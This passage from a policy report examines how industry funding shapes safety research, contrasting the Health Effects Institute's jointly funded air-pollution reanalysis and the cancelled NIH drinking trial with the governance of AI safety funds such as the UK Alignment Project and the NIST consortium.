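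Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object that researchers applied different standards of proof to good and bad news. In one of the election studies, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of a result at least this large arising by chance was 1.5%, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised this to 7.6%, so the result no longer counted as significant. The correction is good practice, but in an earlier study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta had accepted anything below 10%. By that standard, the effect on votes would have been significant even after the correction.

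### Company money in AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) is the largest recent study of funding in AI. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identifies their funders from the acknowledgements. From 2018 to 2022, companies helped fund about 10% of the papers, while public bodies or charities funded 51% without company money. The companies' share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, perhaps because companies increasingly published on their own websites instead.

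The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. This difference does not show that company money leads to more citations, because companies may choose the best researchers, and they pay for tools that thousands of people use and cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The correlation between funding and citations was only 0.133, so funding accounts for about 2% of the variation in citations.

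Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These figures appear to come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with public or charitable money needed 893. This method favours the company-funded group because it is smaller, so the medians are a safer guide.

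The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weak. Company-funded papers cited each other slightly more than other papers cited them, but papers in the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. Company-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to ten fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups. These differences are too small to suggest that companies have taken over the research agenda.

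The study's omissions matter more for AI safety. It stops in 2022, excludes the major conference NeurIPS and does not separate safety research from the rest. Acknowledgements may not mention free computing or early access to a model, which a safety researcher may need more than money. The study also measures attention, so it cannot show whether company-funded papers reach more favourable conclusions about companies' products. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding closer to the subject, that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. That finding also does not measure whether the ties biased the results.

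Strauss and colleagues found that companies favour pre-release research over research on problems that appear in use, which is still the clearest sign of a tilt within safety research. Commercial interest could explain this, because pre-release tests help a developer improve its product and studies of harm to users might help someone sue the developer. But developers have unreleased models that nobody else can test, so they would probably favour pre-release research even if they cared only about safety.

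Cost also pushes academics away from studying people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them in universities, and interviewed 17. The biggest obstacles to studying people were lack of time and money. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon an experiment, estimated to cost $300,000, on how people work with AI. Another said a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000. Research on users would be just as expensive without company money, so academics might still tend to avoid it.

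### The case for company money

The simplest argument for company funding is that much of the research would not exist without it. Wagner thought the academics in the election project could not have run their experiments in 2020 without Meta. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that companies have a business interest in making their models look robust, but others valued the companies' skilled staff and their data on how people use AI. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of industry influence, do not want academia and industry to separate completely, because collaboration gives academics data and helps their ideas reach products.

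Differences in topic can also reflect a sensible division of labour. A developer's engineers are well placed to find out why a safeguard fails during training, while a university is better placed to study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. If each side did what it was good at, company-funded and independent papers would cover different subjects even if companies had no improper influence over what was studied. This difference could therefore be healthy or harmful, depending on whether independent researchers are able to do their share of the work.

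Outside researchers often cannot get the data they need to study social media. In a project under way in 2025 with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes open research, Meta agreed to give four selected laboratories data about teenage users, but did not let them request the content those teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own researchers had already found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories could not discover this, however honest and well funded they were. A university that agreed to study a chatbot's effect on teenagers without seeing any of their conversations would have much the same problem.

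## When has joint public and industry money produced safety science that both sides trusted?

The clearest success is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American research funder that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have jointly supported since 1980. In 2000, HEI confirmed the main findings of two studies that linked air pollution to early death, even though EPA had used those studies to justify rules that carmakers and other industries were fighting. Some critics never accepted the result, but vehicle makers still fund the institute. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped a trial of moderate drinking in 2018, before it produced any results, because staff had courted alcohol companies while planning it. These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they can suggest which safeguards matter but not how often joint funding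 works.

### Why carmakers paid for research on their own exhaust

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test how their emissions affected health. EPA and the companies were on poor terms. Daniel Greenbaum, who was president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) when he wrote *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), calls the research that followed "dueling, defensive science" and says it did not advance anyone's understanding. In 1978 and 1979 the head of EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed that there had to be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

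The law required the companies to pay for tests, and a study that EPA did not believe would do them little good, so they had good reason to want credible research.

### How the institute limits its sponsors' influence

EPA and the vehicle industry normally each provide half of HEI's core funding. EPA and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of its board, none of whom may be affiliated with a sponsor. The board appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

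According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), sponsors give input mainly at the start. Every five years HEI asks them, along with scientists and environmental groups, what it should study, but its committees set the final priorities. The research committee then issues a call for proposals. Outside experts score the applications, the committee picks the best, and the board approves both the choice and the selection process. Sponsors do not help choose or supervise the researchers. If a study involves human subjects or could well influence regulation, outside auditors inspect it halfway through.

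When the work is finished, the researchers must report all their analyses, including those that found nothing. A review committee that had no part in selecting or overseeing the study then assesses the report with help from outside experts. This separation is sensible because people who chose a study and oversaw it for years have some stake in its success. The committee also writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report. Researchers can publish in journals before or after this review without HEI's input, so sponsors don't get the pre-publication review that is common in company contracts.

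HEI also refuses to take positions on policy. If it backed a rule, Greenbaum explained at a 2022 workshop, people would suspect that its later studies were meant to defend that position (National Academies, *Protection of Research Integrity*, 2023). When regulators or companies quote only the findings that suit them, HEI writes to them to clarify what the study found.

This design makes industrial selection harder, because a carmaker cannot direct its money to laboratories whose methods it likes. The sponsors still have some influence, since they help to set the agenda, can block a board member, and decide every five years whether to renew their support. To keep that support, a board could avoid certain questions even if no sponsor asked it to.

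HEI has nevertheless funded work that its industry sponsors had reason to dislike. At its sponsors' urging, it chose three teams to study exposure to very low levels of fine-particle pollution among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. All three found associations with poorer health, which strengthened the case for tighter limits. Other results suited industry better. When HEI exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone under controlled conditions, it found few effects on the heart but confirmed that ozone affects breathing.

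### An early outside check

In 1986 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Health Effects Institute (HEI). GAO's report, *Air Quality Standards*, found that both EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible, objective and of high quality. By then 24 vehicle and engine makers were contributing, so EPA was getting two dollars of research for each federal dollar. GAO found no reason to stop the funding.

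At the time of this review, HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects, which were estimated to cost $15 million. The sponsors had few results to judge, so their good opinion must have rested at least partly on how HEI was organised and whom it had appointed. HEI also had not yet faced a dispute as large as the one that came a decade later.

EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy. The share was probably not higher partly because the committee was independent, and a committee free to ignore its sponsors will sometimes study things they do not need. GAO suggested that EPA and HEI discuss topics more openly so that they could agree on more of them.

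### Two studies and an expensive rule

HEI faced its hardest test over fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (Dockery et al., 1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, with a margin of error from 8% to 47%. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues reported a 17% difference in a much larger group recruited by the American Cancer Society.

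EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles in 1997. Trucking groups said compliance would cost their industry $45 billion a year. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* recalls that carmakers, power companies, steelmakers and others spent "untold millions" trying to disprove the science and defeat the rules. Harvard has an interest in defending its own study, but *Drive against diesel*, a 2000 report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, also describes how the American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups attacked both studies.

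Some of the scientific objections were reasonable. People in polluted cities might also exercise less or breathe more secondhand smoke, and the studies might not have adjusted enough for these differences. The pollution measurements covered only one to nine years, while the damage might build up over decades. Critics wanted to check the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality and refused to give their records to industry lawyers.

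Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists pressed EPA to get the data released, which led EPA to press Harvard and the American Cancer Society. In April 1997 a Harvard dean, James Ware, wrote to Greenbaum to offer HEI the Six Cities data and ask for an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include its study.

### Who got to see the data

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how carefully HEI chose the people who would check the two studies. Its board first appointed nine experts to oversee the project and excluded anyone affiliated with either study. The board considered what scientists had said publicly about the proposed limits, and how they had said it, but did not automatically exclude them for having spoken. This was probably wise, because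 excluding everyone with an opinion on such a prominent dispute might have ruled out many of the people who understood the subject best.

The experts held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to decide which questions a reanalysis should answer. Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe then applied to do the reanalysis. After judging the teams' skills, the experts checked for conflicts of interest, such as having advocated for or against the new limits, worked closely with the original researchers, or helped write EPA's review of the science. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, so neither an American regulator nor an American company employed the team.

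In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on access to the data. Krewski's team could use all the original data, but only in a secure computing facility, and had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. HEI's reviewers could also see the data if they signed confidentiality agreements. Anyone else needed the original researchers' written consent to see the original records. The original researchers answered questions and commented on the plans, but took no part in the reanalysis. They had no veto, but could publish a reply in the same volume as the results.

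Setting this up took 11 months from Ware's letter, and the results took another 28. HEI also sought public comment on the analysis plan and hired a separate group to audit samples of the original records. According to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena*, the whole effort took 30 researchers three years. EPA issued its limits long before they finished, so the reanalysis could only inform the next review.

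### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team began by repeating the original calculations with the same data and methods.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Difference in fine particles between the cleanest and dirtiest cities (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Increase in death rate, original study | 26% | 17% |
| Increase in death rate, reanalysis | 28% | 18% |

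The auditors found a few errors in how the original researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them made no material difference. They could not audit the American Cancer Society study's pollution data, so the team built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

The reanalysis closely matched the original figures from both studies, but the two studies' results differed from each other. If risk compounds evenly as pollution rises, the reanalysis implies that each extra 10 micrograms raised the death rate by about 14% in the Six Cities study and 7% in the American Cancer Society study. The smaller study covered just six cities, so chance or some other difference between the cities could explain the gap.

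Repeating the calculation would not reveal mistaken assumptions, so the team then changed them. Adding information that the original researchers had collected but not used, including physical activity, lung function and marital status, barely changed the results. The team also tried adding characteristics of the cities, such as income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most of these made little difference, but the association with fine particles weakened when the team accounted for population change or for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel.

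Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and death rates, so ten cities in one region provide less independent evidence than ten scattered across the country. The original analysis had treated every city as independent. Krewski's team tried several corrections, and all of them somewhat reduced the estimated effect of pollution. In the Six Cities study, the effect also fell substantially when the team allowed for the decline in pollution over time, though it remained statistically significant. The association was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

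HEI's review panel warned that the reanalysis might have overcorrected for neighbouring cities. Fine particles spread across whole regions, so the correction could remove part of their real effect. The panel also noted that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths, and it agreed with Krewski's team that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

The reanalysis confirmed the association but left its size and exact cause more open than the original papers had. It gave industry some useful arguments, especially about sulphur dioxide, but contradicted the claim that the studies were unsound. An institute trying to please either EPA or carmakers would have had good reason to leave out the results that helped the other side.

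### Who accepted it

Reactions were mixed when HEI previewed the results in spring 2000. The American Lung Association declared that they vindicated EPA. Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA* also quotes Glenn Keller, president of the Engine Manufacturers Association, who had not seen the study but said of particles and health that "certainly there is some connection". Keller wanted to know whether there was a level below which particles did little harm. His comments were one trade body's view and not a formal concession, but they moved the argument from whether the link existed to where the limit should be.

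Steven Milloy, a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute, was not persuaded by the reanalysis. In *The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News column published a week after the full report, he said it was "hardly a surprise" that the same data and methods had produced the same answer. He complained that the reanalysis still ignored diet and genetics and relied on health information that 70,000 volunteers had collected from friends, family and neighbours. He also claimed that adding exercise reduced the estimated risk by almost 30%, whereas HEI reported that none of the added personal characteristics materially changed the findings.

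Milloy had a point about the data, because a reanalysis cannot recover information that nobody collected. If volunteers recorded people's habits badly in 1982, no statistical method could fully correct that in 2000. But he gave little credit to the tests that went beyond repeating the first analyses, some of which had weakened their results in the direction he favoured.

The dispute over access lasted much longer. In 2013 the Republican-controlled House Science Committee voted to let its chairman, Lamar Smith, subpoena EPA for the data. The committee's *Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science* describes this as its first subpoena in 21 years. In a letter to the committee's senior Democrat, Smith objected that only "a select few" could analyse the data (House Science Committee, 2013).

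Smith was right that access remained narrow. HEI had satisfied people who were willing to trust a well-chosen team, but anyone who distrusted the team still could not repeat its work. Publishing the records could have exposed people who had shared their medical details in confidence, so HEI's approach was a reasonable compromise. It probably persuaded more people than either Harvard or an industry consultant could have alone, but it could not persuade those who rejected all confidential evidence.

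Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen were all still funding HEI in 2025, a quarter of a century after the reanalysis, which is better evidence of industry's trust. They may have stayed only because HEI is cheap, or because they want to be close to research that will influence regulation. But they could have left at any five-year renewal if they had thought HEI was working against them.

### The institute's money and work now

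The sponsors' contributions have recently become less even. Accounts from the Health Effects Institute (HEI) show that EPA's grants for its main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry's contribution stayed at about $5.3 million. EPA also paid $5.1 million for a separate programme on energy. Including that money, EPA supplied 56% of HEI's total income of $13.3 million and industry supplied 40%. HEI spent about $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million.

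EPA's longer-term commitment has shrunk too. Greenbaum, O'Keefe and Shaikh's *Health Effects Institute (2015-2020)* reports on a five-year grant of $25 million. The current grant, which runs from September 2025 to August 2030, is worth $15 million according to HigherGov, a site that compiles federal spending records. This 40% cut, before inflation, could make HEI more dependent on the vehicle makers, even though none of its rules has changed. HigherGov also lists the government's goals for the grant, which include clean air, "American energy dominance" and bringing back jobs in the car industry. These goals are a reminder that EPA answers to politicians, though they are not evidence of interference.

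HEI has continued to publish work that supports regulation. In a 2025 study of birth outcomes, Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and colleagues found little benefit from local measures to reduce traffic congestion, but concluded that national limits on exhaust had probably helped. HEI's energy programme, which oil and gas companies help fund, published evidence that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure. Another team found small increases in barium and strontium in some Pennsylvania water and linked them to leaks or spills.

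The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has continued its work despite the smaller grant. For 2026 it planned new studies on the use of satellite data in health research, and it expects to examine the combined effects of data centres on people nearby. In November 2026 it was inviting applications for a three-year research award and for its 2027 conference.

### The drinking trial

The NIH trial shows how public officials can undermine research they want to succeed. It was meant to test whether one drink a day reduces heart disease and diabetes, which earlier studies could not settle because moderate drinkers differ from abstainers in many other ways. The trial would have randomly assigned about 7,800 people to drink daily or avoid alcohol. Alcohol companies including Heineken and Anheuser-Busch InBev pledged about two-thirds of the roughly $100 million cost.

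The trial had formal safeguards against industry influence. The alcohol companies' money went through a separate non-profit, the Foundation for the NIH, and NIH had its usual system of competition and peer review. But in June 2018 an advisory working group told the NIH director that staff at NIH's alcohol institute had been in frequent contact with the industry since 2013, apparently to persuade it to pay for the trial, and that some of them had hidden important facts from colleagues. The scientist who later led the trial had also been in close touch with senior staff before the competition, which gave him an advantage over other applicants.

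The working group concluded that these contacts appeared to have biased the case for the trial towards showing a benefit from moderate drinking. It also doubted that anyone would believe or act on the results. NIH ended the trial the same month. The trial had collected hardly any data and nobody had falsified it, and a larger or longer trial might have answered the question well. But once the history was public, people would have suspected the companies of buying even an honest finding in favour of moderate drinking.

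### What plausibly made the difference

Both projects had public and private money, outside experts and formal competition, so none of these can be enough on its own. The projects differed in how people used them.

| | HEI's reanalysis | NIH's drinking trial |
|---|---|---|
| How it began | Industry, Congress and scientists demanded a check on disputed studies | NIH staff sought company money for a trial they wanted |
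| Early contact with industry | Through a workshop and an advisory board that also included other interests | Through private meetings and messages |
| Choice of researchers | Experts chose among 13 teams after screening for conflicts | The eventual leader had an advantage before the competition |
| Interests of the public sponsor | Opposed to those of many companies | Close to those of the companies |
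| Outcome | Full publication, with some critics unconvinced | Termination before any results |

The most important difference was probably that HEI's sponsors had conflicting interests. EPA and the carmakers distrusted each other, so each had a reason to watch for the other's influence on HEI. In the drinking trial, officials and companies both wanted the project to go ahead, and the officials did not act as a check on the companies. Equal contributions would not have changed that, because a government that wanted a favourable result as much as its industry did could pay for 90% of a study without making it independent.

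The timing of safeguards also mattered, because those that apply only after researchers submit proposals cannot undo earlier private conversations that determined what the proposals would say. HEI's sponsors make their suggestions alongside other groups, before its committees decide. An intermediary such as the Foundation for the NIH can keep a company from paying a scientist directly, but it offers little protection if staff on the public side have already discussed the study with the company.

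Some of HEI's critics doubt that its model would work in every industry. At the 2022 workshop, Gary Ruskin of US Right to Know, a group that investigates food and chemical companies, called a similar partnership in those industries a "nonstarter". He said corporate documents showed that Coca-Cola and other makers of processed food had promoted public-private partnerships to limit regulation and win over public bodies. Clive Green, an executive at the drug company AstraZeneca, said other industries had asked about his company's rules on research ethics and then rejected them because they wanted more involvement in the research. A company that joins a consortium mainly to influence it would presumably object to HEI's rules, so a government could learn something about companies' motives by proposing the rules and seeing who refuses.

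Lisa Bero, an editor at Cochrane, the network that reviews medical evidence, argued at the same workshop that openness does not guarantee independence. She wanted independent researchers and funders to control a study from start to finish. HEI comes fairly close to this, although its sponsors still approve the board. Its audits also check for mistakes and invented data, which can occur even when researchers have no ties to industry.

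HEI had other advantages that had little to do with its rules. In 2000 it had 28 industry sponsors that competed with each other, so losing one would not have ruined it. Scientists could measure air pollution without a carmaker's permission, while much AI safety research needs access that only the developer can give. Access was even easier for the reanalysis, because the disputed records were held by Harvard and the American Cancer Society rather than by carmakers. Carmakers also probably would not have accepted so little control over the research if the 1977 law had not required them to do any.

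## What do the existing AI safety consortia do, and who controls them?

Most existing schemes give researchers money, computing time or a seat in a working group, and governments run most of them. One of the largest, the UK-led Alignment Project, has awarded about £27 million to some 60 projects, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Its selection process limits the companies' influence, but its rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria and set its own publication terms. The American consortium has far more members but no research fund. It is too early to judge most of the results.

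### The Alignment Project's money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology ministry, leads the Alignment Project. The Project supports research on alignment, meaning ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the Project's budget at over £15 million when it opened on 30 July 2025. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million of computing credits.

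By February 2026 the Project's funding had reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government body were among the new backers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, 21% of the total and nearly half of what the Project raised after its launch. The two announcements do not give the amounts paid by the British government, Anthropic or Microsoft. If the £27 million includes Amazon's credits, OpenAI and Amazon may have supplied as much as 39% of it. With Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions, companies could have provided more than half.

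The technology news site DIGIT called £27 million a rounding error compared with the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the backers took the effort. OpenAI, then close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion, contributed $7.5 million, less than a thousandth of one per cent of that valuation. The small sum also matters for control, because OpenAI could stop paying with almost no effect on its finances, while the Project would lose a fifth of its money.

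### How the fund chose its projects

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million.

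The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the selection process. AISI first checked who was eligible, then gave the short initial proposals to its own researchers, called research sponsors. They judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility and novelty, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could deliver. A proposal had to pass on every point. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its plan with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions.

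AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. This was a sensible precaution, and NIH's drinking trial would have benefited from a similar one. But the sponsors had already helped to reduce 800 proposals to 101, and the panel rejected only about four in ten of the proposals it saw, so AISI's own staff had more influence over what the fund supported than the independent panel did.

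AISI says it considered conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Its guidance does not name the panel or board members or explain who appoints them, so an applicant who suspected a reviewer of having ties to a rival or a sponsor would have had no way to check.

A bigger weakness is that the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". In a true pooled fund, sponsors give up this choice when they contribute. Successful teams also sign agreements with whichever funder or funders are paying, and the terms may differ between funders. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a pooled fund and partly a shared application system through which several funders can find projects they like.

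When funders choose projects separately, a study can go unfunded even though nobody vetoes it. Suppose the government and two companies can each afford 20 projects, and the panel ranks a study of one company's safeguards 25th. If they pooled their money, they would fund the top 60 projects, including this study. If they choose separately, the government might fund the top 20 while both companies pass over the study for projects they are more comfortable with. AISI has not reported that anything like this happened, but its rules would permit it.

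OpenAI's money seems to have had less influence on the first round than its size suggests. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not affect selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. OpenAI's claim is plausible because full applications were due in October 2025, four months before its role became public, so most applicants could not have shaped their proposals to please it. But Anthropic and Amazon had been backers from the start, and applicants to any later round would know about OpenAI too.

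### The advisers and their ties

Seven outside experts advise the Project. The AI Security Institute says they "guide the direction and research focus", but they have no stated role in choosing grants. Five hold university or research-institute posts in computer science or psychology. The others are Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind.

The official list understates the ties to companies. It describes Zico Kolter only as a Carnegie Mellon University professor, but he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Kolter was already advising the Project when it launched, before OpenAI's grant, so the grant was not how he got his seat. Still, readers of an announcement about the grant would want to know that he had joined OpenAI's board.

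AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is on the advisory board and also founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, to make the reasoning easier for people to inspect. The project may well have deserved the money, but AISI's announcement of the award, which names Bengio as LawZero's founder, does not mention his advisory role or how the reviewers dealt with it.

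The field is small, so a fund that excluded everyone with a connection would lose much of the available expertise. HEI's board faced the same difficulty when it chose experts for its air pollution reanalysis, so it screened them and published its reasons. The Alignment Project could reassure outsiders with very little effort by listing its advisers' paid posts and saying who stepped aside from which decisions.

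### What grantees may publish

When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their publications, AISI said that any restrictions depend on the project and the funder, and that researchers should check with the funder before releasing results. Start-ups that take investment may face further limits to protect commercial information, because their investors receive a share of the company. AISI also said the funding agreement was typically not negotiable. Applicants therefore could not know what they would be free to publish until they knew which funder would pay for their work.

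The science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has the clearest terms, though its model agreement covers only the grants it funds itself. Researchers own their results, and the ministry receives a free licence to use, publish and pass them on. The clauses on confidentiality, intellectual property and publicity do not require researchers to submit papers for approval, and the agreement lists publication among the costs the grant can cover. These terms are much better than those in the company contracts that Washburn examined.

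The definition of "confidential information" could still cause trouble, because it includes anything the parties develop during the funded work. Researchers have to protect only the information that belongs to the ministry, and their own results belong to them, so the definition shouldn't restrict an ordinary paper. But grantees also work with AISI's researchers, typically in monthly calls, and it may be less clear who owns an idea that came out of those calls.

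The ministry has stronger powers over the project itself. It reviews each grant every month and can change the scope or budget with reasonable notice, while the researchers cannot change the project. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. If a university employee brings the ministry "into disrepute" while the grant is running, the ministry can suspend payment or demand its money back, although it must offer a chance to put things right if it thinks that is possible.

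These are probably general conditions for government grants, not ones aimed at critics of AI policy, but they could still make a researcher hesitate. If a team found that a safeguard the government had publicly praised did not work, an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment might be able to deter publication by threatening to reduce the team's budget, even without a right to block the paper. The signed agreements may be different, because the published model agreement still contains a drafting comment beside the list of defaults in which one official asks another whether the text needs changing.

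The agreement also gives outsiders some ways to check on the ministry. The ministry can publish the contract with confidential details removed, freedom of information law applies to it, and the National Audit Office can examine how a university used the money for up to seven years afterwards. Private funders do not normally accept such scrutiny.

### The independence question

When the Project launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that its heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence. The article also noted that AISI tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements, without direct access to their internal parameters or training data. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, replied that alignment research was "a global public good" and needed deep international collaboration. That is a good reason to fund the research, but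 it does not address who influences it.

AISI's procedures do more to limit a single company's influence. Giving money does not earn a company a seat on the advisory board, AISI's staff and panels make most of the selection decisions, and several governments and charities provide funding alongside the companies. This makes it hard for one company to block a proposal, since another funder could support it. The procedures offer less protection against a preference that all the funders share.

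The British government may share some of the companies' preferences. In its launch announcement, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and help Britain stay competitive. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the research as a way to build the trust needed for adoption. A government can sincerely want AI to be both safe and widely used, and most safety research serves both aims. But HEI benefited from having sponsors who distrusted each other, and a ministry that wants the public to trust AI has less reason to welcome evidence that AI is untrustworthy.

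OpenAI's account of its grant also shows which research the company thinks outsiders should do. The company says developers are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, while independent teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. Two of the three projects AISI showcased fit this division closely. Economists at Yale and MIT are using incentive theory to study how people might control AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

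Both could prove important, and neither threatens any company's product. The Project offers its grantees cloud computing, credits for querying models and expert advice, but its published terms do not promise access to unreleased models, training data or internal records. It therefore helps more people work on alignment but does little to help them check the systems its sponsors sell. The AI Security Institute's own staff are better placed to do that, since the institute advertises "priority access to top models" when it recruits. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

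### One round, and perhaps no second

The first results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and the charity Coefficient Giving. The paper deals with midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning, and cites work on related methods by OpenAI and Anthropic. The Alignment Project, a fund that both companies support, has therefore paid outsiders to test an approach the companies are exploring themselves. That is encouraging, though a single paper is little evidence of how the fund would handle a damaging result.

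Most of the other projects have had little time to run, because AISI announced the awards in February 2026. It recommended that projects last six to 24 months, or four to six months if AISI paid for them directly. The grants can pay a doctoral student for work on a project but are not meant to cover a whole doctorate, so the fund is better suited to supporting established teams than to training new researchers.

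In February the government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. *Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), also told applicants to expect this. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. The fund had just raised £12 million and turned away more than 90% of its applicants, so a lack of interest or of recent donors seems an unlikely explanation.

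The change is awkward for researchers who planned to apply again. A university is unlikely to create a permanent post, or a student to choose a field, because of one round of grants. AISI may have wanted to see what the first 60 projects produced before funding more. That would be reasonable, but it would help if AISI said so.

### The American consortium

On 8 February 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support its new AI Safety Institute. The consortium was to help write guidelines on testing models for dangerous abilities, attacking them to find weaknesses, managing risk and marking AI-generated content. NIST said the consortium would lay the foundations for "a new measurement science in AI safety".

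NIST's list of founding members includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also includes testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, several universities, and groups that often criticise technology companies, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Other members are less closely connected to AI safety, including many banks, the New York Public Library and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids.

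Members take part through a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside organisations share staff, knowledge or equipment. The laboratory cannot give its partners money under such a contract, so members bring their own resources to the working groups. NIST decides what the groups work on. The arrangement costs the public very little, but it favours organisations like Microsoft, which can easily spare an engineer for a year of meetings, over small civil rights groups, which may struggle to send anyone.

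The five big developers made up less than 3% of the membership, so no company could dominate by numbers. But they held most of the information that the others needed, and a working group cannot make a company share its data by voting. Wide membership is more useful for agreeing on a common test than for finding out what is inside a particular model.

The government had more control over the consortium than any company did. When it announced the consortium in 2024, it tied the work to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That March, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. In it, NIST no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills it wanted, and it asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, the government renamed the host institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

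Members could work on the new priorities or leave, but neither choice would restore the old ones. A future administration could change the priorities again just as quickly. The episode supports the worry about government sponsors that arose in the study of public health trials, although here the government changed the research questions rather than suppressing a particular result.

The consortium's achievements are hard to judge from outside. Readers of a grant-funded paper can see who wrote it and who paid, but when an agency publishes a guideline after 50 organisations have commented on the draft, readers can't easily tell which suggestions improved it or whether a developer persuaded the agency to drop a demanding test. The consortium may have done useful work of this kind, but its size is not evidence that it did.

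### Doctoral and research programmes

The Dutch programme ROBUST is much closer to a consortium in the usual sense. It began in 2023 under the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, a national network of laboratories, and was planned to run for ten years. Its budget was about €87 million, of which the Dutch Research Council committed €25 million and the economics ministry €7.5 million. Most of the rest was to come from the participating universities, companies and public organisations.

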